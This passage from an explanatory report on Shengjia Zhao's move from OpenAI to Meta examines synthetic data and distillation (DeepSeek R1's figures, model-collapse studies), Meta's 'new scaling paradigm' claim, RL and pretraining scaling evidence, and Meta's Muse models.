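Zhao is not among the paper's 15 authors, though Hongyu Ren is. This suggests that Zhao did not have a leading role in the project, but it is weak evidence about Zhao's role in OpenAI's other synthetic data work, most of which the company has never described. OpenAI has meanwhile extended the idea beyond text. OpenAI's *Researcher, Synthetic RL* shows that by June 2026 the company was recruiting for a separate team that trains models with synthetic environments and feedback, including simulators and self-play,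 in which a model practises against itself.

### DeepSeek's published figures

DeepSeek has been far more open about the data behind R1. It took a version of the model partway through its RL training, had it write several solutions to each problem, and kept only the correct ones. For some problems, another DeepSeek model checked the solution against a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation. It trained its base model on all 800,000 before a final round of RL.

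DeepSeek then used the same examples to train six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, without any RL. The results on the 2024 AIME were striking:

| Model | Training method | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
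| Qwen, 32 billion | Its own RL, more than 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| R1, 671 billion | Full R1 training | 79.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student beat o1-preview's 44.6% on the same exam, four months after OpenAI released that model. The two 32-billion-parameter rows are the most informative, because they compare distillation with RL on the same base model. Distillation from a strong teacher worked much better than training the smaller model with RL and cost much less, though the comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits would probably still require stronger base models and more RL.

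These figures also help explain why the person in charge of synthetic data would be valuable to a company like Meta. Once a laboratory has one very good reasoning model, it can use a fairly small, well-filtered dataset to transfer much of that ability to cheap models.

### Model collapse and synthetic data in pretraining

The best-known objection to training on model-written text is "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. The models got worse with each generation, first losing rare content and eventually producing nonsense.

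Sampling explains much of this. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case neither the successor nor later generations can learn it. Rare facts disappear while common ones survive, so the text becomes steadily more uniform. Each model's errors also enter the next model's training data.

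Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on throwing away the old data at every step. They compared this with adding each generation's text to everything that came before, including the original human data. In a simple case, linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly or put a limit on it. If $E_1$ is the error of the first model, trained on real data, then after $n$ generations

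$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

Replacing the data for ten generations makes the error ten times as large, while accumulating it never raises the error by more than about 64%. With accumulation, each generation's data is a smaller part of the total, so new errors matter less and less. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. But the accumulated dataset keeps growing, so training on all of it takes more and more compute.

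The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Shumailov's group also ran a version that kept 10% of the original data, and found only minor deterioration. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Nathan Lambert attributes collapse mostly to unfiltered loops in which one model trains on its own output. He recommends using real data and several different teachers, removing duplicates, and filtering strictly. His reading is fair, because AI companies have no reason to throw away their human data, and a good checker adds information that the model didn't have. But a filter catches only the problems it tests for, so one that checks mathematical answers won't detect that the prose has become monotonous or that the teacher's output has some other flaw.

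A company short of good web text needs synthetic data that improves pretraining as well as avoiding collapse. Microsoft Research reported in July 2025 that synthetic data follows scaling laws like those for natural data, so developers can forecast its benefits from smaller runs. Its system, SynthLLM, selects good web pages on a subject, combines ideas from several of them into new questions, and has open models write the answers. In these tests, the gains began to level off at around 300 billion tokens.

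In August 2025 DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reported that models trained on BeyondWeb, its collection of rewritten web text, outperformed those trained on the leading public synthetic datasets. The result deserves some caution because DatologyAI was testing its own product, but its competitors would probably accept its point that good synthetic data is hard to make.

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a paper on Apple's research site, has the most useful comparison of synthetic and real text. The researchers trained a model to write one document from another related one, and used it to expand a fixed collection of real text. Adding the synthetic documents always beat repeating the real text, and it delivered up to 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique real text.

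All three methods rework human documents, so they extend the supply of real text without replacing it. Bubeck made a bolder claim for GPT-5, that o3's lessons would teach things "in a way that the raw web simply never could". That may be true, because o3 had learned from RL as well as from the web, but OpenAI has not published an experiment testing it.

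## Meta's recruitment of Zhao and its claim of a new scaling paradigm, 2025 to 2026

Meta was struggling with its AI models when it hired Zhao. Llama 4, the model family it released in April 2025, had performed below expectations. According to Fortune, critics said Meta had published misleading benchmark figures for it, and the company kept delaying the family's largest model. Unlike OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others, Meta had no reasoning model.

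That April, Zuckerberg asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the training-data supplier Scale AI. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Wang replied with a long memo whose first principle was "talent density", meaning a small team of very good people. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and made Wang its chief AI officer. Fortune (2025), citing people with knowledge of the hires, reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on 27 June: Zhao, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi.

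### The June memo as a recruiting document

Three days later, Zuckerberg announced 11 recruits in a memo to staff. He was still hiring, and told employees to expect more people in the coming weeks. A list of famous products is more useful for recruiting than a precise account of what each person did. The memo describes six of the 11 as co-creators of OpenAI products. It lists three of them, including Zhao, as co-creators of o3, for which OpenAI credited more than 300 people.

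The memo doesn't credit anyone with o1 by name. The closest entry is Trapit Bansal's, which says he "pioneered RL on chain of thought" and co-created the "o-series". The memo credits Ren with o1-mini, and "all mini models" in Zhao's entry would include it too. OpenAI's credits page lists Bansal, Ren and Zhao as foundational contributors to o1. The omission of o1 from Zhao's entry is therefore weak evidence about his part in it. Bansal's entry is more informative, because it shows that in June Meta credited him rather than Zhao with o1's central method.

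### The "new scaling paradigm"

On 25 July Zuckerberg announced on Threads that Zhao was chief scientist of the new lab. He wrote, in a post quoted by Verdict, that Zhao had "pioneered several breakthroughs including a new scaling paradigm". Wang used the same phrase in his own announcement. Neither man said which paradigm he meant, and TechCrunch inferred that it was o1.

Meta's claim of a new scaling paradigm most naturally refers to o1. A scaling paradigm is a dependable way to improve models by using more of some resource, and OpenAI had published curves for two such resources with o1, RL compute and test-time compute. Zhao's strongest research credit is also for o1. Wagner called him a key researcher on o1, and The Decoder said he had worked on the o-series, but the press adds little independent support. Wagner's evidence seems to be OpenAI's credits page, which he slightly misquotes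 as listing "foundational researchers".

The main difficulty with identifying the paradigm as o1 is that, within four weeks, Meta credited both Bansal and Zhao with pioneering much the same thing. Both could deserve the credit, though in that case "pioneered" can't mean that Zhao had the idea alone. Perhaps Bansal developed the method and Zhao worked out how to scale it, but no public document describes that division of work.

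Synthetic data is the best alternative explanation of Meta's claim. According to the memo, Zhao led this work at OpenAI, and a company that can turn compute into useful training text can scale that process. One example is the curriculum that o3 generated for GPT-5, which OpenAI described two weeks after Zuckerberg's post. But OpenAI never published a scaling curve for it, and "a new scaling paradigm" would be a strange way to describe it to the public when o1 had already made the phrase familiar. Zhao's work on small models fits worse. Although distillation reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability, the teacher model limits how capable the student can become.

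Zuckerberg could also have meant unpublished work at OpenAI, because Meta had good reason not to describe a rival's secret methods. A discovery at Meta is less likely, because Zhao had been there for only about a month. o1 is by far the most likely meaning, possibly together with the synthetic data work that supported it. The phrase still adds almost no evidence of Zhao's share of the work beyond OpenAI's credits page, because neither Zuckerberg nor Wang had been at OpenAI to see it.

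### The reported near-return to OpenAI

In August 2025 the Financial Times gave another account of the appointment, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). The newspaper reported that Zhao had threatened to leave Meta and had signed paperwork to return to OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter said Meta then gave him the title of chief scientist.

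Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that Zhao had co-founded the lab and held a leadership role from the start. Zuckerberg had said the same in his July post, calling Zhao "our lead scientist from day one" and describing the new title as a way to "formalize" his role. As The Decoder points out, this doesn't contradict the Financial Times, because Zhao could have led the lab informally, threatened to quit, and received the title as a result.

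Wagner reports that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months. Much of that search must have happened before Zhao arrived in June, so it doesn't disprove Meta's version, but it suggests that Meta had not settled on Zhao for the title when it hired him. The Financial Times account is credible, though it rests on anonymous sources and Zhao doesn't appear to have commented on it. If it is right, Zuckerberg wrote his praise of Zhao partly to keep him, which is another reason not to rely on its exact wording.

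Two other recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, did return to OpenAI, each after less than a month. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta in April and then moved to the superintelligence team, also left. Meta said that only Knight had belonged to the core group, TBD Lab, and that Verma and Agarwal had worked in the wider organisation.

OpenAI's head of human resources publicly called Meta's recruiting tactics "desperate" and "unethical", and Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. These complaints about Meta's methods don't help establish what Zhao had done at OpenAI.

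### Zhao's position and public statements

Reports differed on who Zhao's boss was. Wagner wrote that he would report to Wang, while The Decoder wrote that he would report to Zuckerberg. The confusion probably came from Zuckerberg's post, which said Zhao would set the research agenda "working directly with me and Alex". Fortune (2025) reported that an August reorganisation put all of Meta's AI work under Meta Superintelligence Labs, in four groups covering research, training, products and infrastructure. The details came from an email by Wang that Business Insider had published. Zhao led research as chief scientist, and all four leaders reported to Wang, so Wang is more likely to have been Zhao's boss, at least from August 2025.

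Zhao was one of two chief scientists at Meta that summer. Yann LeCun, who had been at the company for over a decade, remained chief scientist of FAIR, its older research group, and also reported to Wang, according to Wagner's source.

Meta does not appear to have announced a successor to Zhao by December 2026, so he is probably still in the post, but there is no direct confirmation from late 2026.

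Zhao's best-known statement about the job is the Threads post in which he accepted it, written on the day of his promotion. VentureBeat quotes him as looking forward to "building asi" (artificial superintelligence) and "aligning it to empower people". Aligning a system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Zhao's aim of empowering people fits Zuckerberg's slogan of "personal superintelligence for everyone", but he didn't say how Meta would check that such a system was aligned or what it would do if the check failed. He does not seem to have set out his views on scaling or safety in public since then, and the post gives little basis for judging his approach to safety.

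### How far reinforcement learning scales

If the new paradigm was RL on chains of thought, later research can test how dependable it is. The most direct study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, several of them at Meta. Agarwal is one of its authors and Zhao is not. The researchers spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on comparing ways to do RL. They trained models on mathematics problems, measured how often the models solved problems held back from training, and fitted a curve to the results:

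$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the success rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, $R_0$ is the rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint of 45% at 10,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 1$. With ten times that compute it scores 57%, and with a hundred times, just under 60%. When compute is on a logarithmic axis, the curve looks almost straight near the midpoint, like the graphs OpenAI published for o1, but it flattens further out.

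The study found that some choices in the training recipe raise the performance a model can eventually reach, while many others only change how quickly it gets there. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL and used it for a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run predicted the rest well. Similar predictability made companies willing to pay for pretraining, so RL deserves to be called a scaling paradigm.

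The ceiling is a serious limit, though, because once a run gets close to it, a laboratory needs a better recipe or a better base model. The larger of the two models in the study had a higher ceiling. These experiments used mostly mathematics and far less compute than the leading laboratories have, so the fitted numbers don't apply to OpenAI's models, but the flattening probably does.

### Pretraining accelerates again

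In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that make it hard to defend the view, common in 2025 press accounts, that RL was the successor to pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. To show how that training has progressed, he released OpenAI's record of "log-perplexity", the pretraining loss described in the first section.

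Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The researchers fitted two straight lines, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

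Small changes in loss matter because they compound with each token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives GPT-4's loss as about 0.91 and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so this drop in loss raises it from 40% to 47%. Over 100 tokens, the difference makes the real code about 3 million times as probable.

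RL can't have produced this improvement directly. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures the raw pretrained model and doesn't depend on the RL stage that follows. Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time too. RL may still have helped indirectly, since a reasoning model can write training data for the next base model and help researchers with their work.

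In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. In this account, a model known as Spud combined two years of research progress in about March 2026, close to when METR's graph bends. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis that others have to beat.

The published figures give gw some support. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4's was 0.08 lower, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the slow trend's rate. The period between GPT-4 and 2026 therefore added little to the trend. The fall over the whole period isn't extraordinary, but it is surprising how much of it came in 2026. With the illustrative exponent of −0.05 from the first section and no floor, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute, or a little under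 a threefold increase each year for three and a half years. With a floor, it would take more.

The graph plots loss against time, so it can't show how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. For this reason, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. The test text is also all code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could do better on it without improving as much at everything else.

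Better methods can still save a lot of compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic, which builds coding agents, tested its own recipe and compared it with open-weight models, not OpenAI's. The gains also shrank as compute grew. On private code, Magic's error fell by 0.024 bits per byte with one tenfold increase in compute, 0.020 with the next and only 0.008 with the last.

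### Dividing the credit between the two stages

RL still appears to be important. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that continues into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models accounted for that change, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL gave both companies the same boost at different times. The timing fits, but other changes that each company made in the same months could also explain the speedups.

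*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, is the best attempt to separate the two stages. Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, later ones scored higher on the index. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The kind of text used to measure loss made no important difference to the result.

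So about half of recent progress in these models would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. RL accounts for only part of that half, because post-training also includes distillation, through which open-weight developers can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for closed models. Still, an estimate near one half fits the rest of the evidence much better than the idea that one stage has replaced the other.

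The sudden fall in loss for OpenAI's models has also not produced an equally sudden rise in measured ability. METR's proposed explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This may be why the loss figures break from their trend while two capability indexes, including Epoch's, don't. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If it is right, a company's gains from a better base model are still limited by how well the model uses a long chain of thought, which o1 was trained to do.

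### What Meta reports about its own models

Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first reasoning model, on 8 April 2026, nine months after hiring Zhao. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a model that works with images and text, uses tools and can coordinate several agents, and presents it as the first step in a planned series of larger models. In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced an update that improved coding and agentic work and added a setting for maximum reasoning.

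Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, in a standard version and a stronger one, Muse Wonder Full. Witman describes it as the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. In his June 2025 memo Zuckerberg had aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", so by Meta's own judgement the lab was only slightly late. Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

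Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the new models build on the company's scaling work in both pretraining and RL. It also reports an experiment on how the two interact. Meta's researchers varied test-time compute by running Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. At each level, they scored the models on the kinds of task that post-training had targeted and on others that it had not.

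More test-time compute improved both models' results on the unfamiliar tasks by a similar amount. But when the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger, stronger base model, which it says lets the gains from post-training carry over to new kinds of work. That is plausible and agrees with the RL study, which found a higher ceiling for its larger model. The evidence is limited, however, because Meta compared only two finished models, chose both sets of tasks itself, and may have changed more than the base model between them.

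Zuckerberg spoke of a new scaling paradigm when he introduced the lab, but the lab credits much of its best model's breadth to the old one. Meta's account of the scaling effort credits "teams across Meta" and doesn't single out Zhao.
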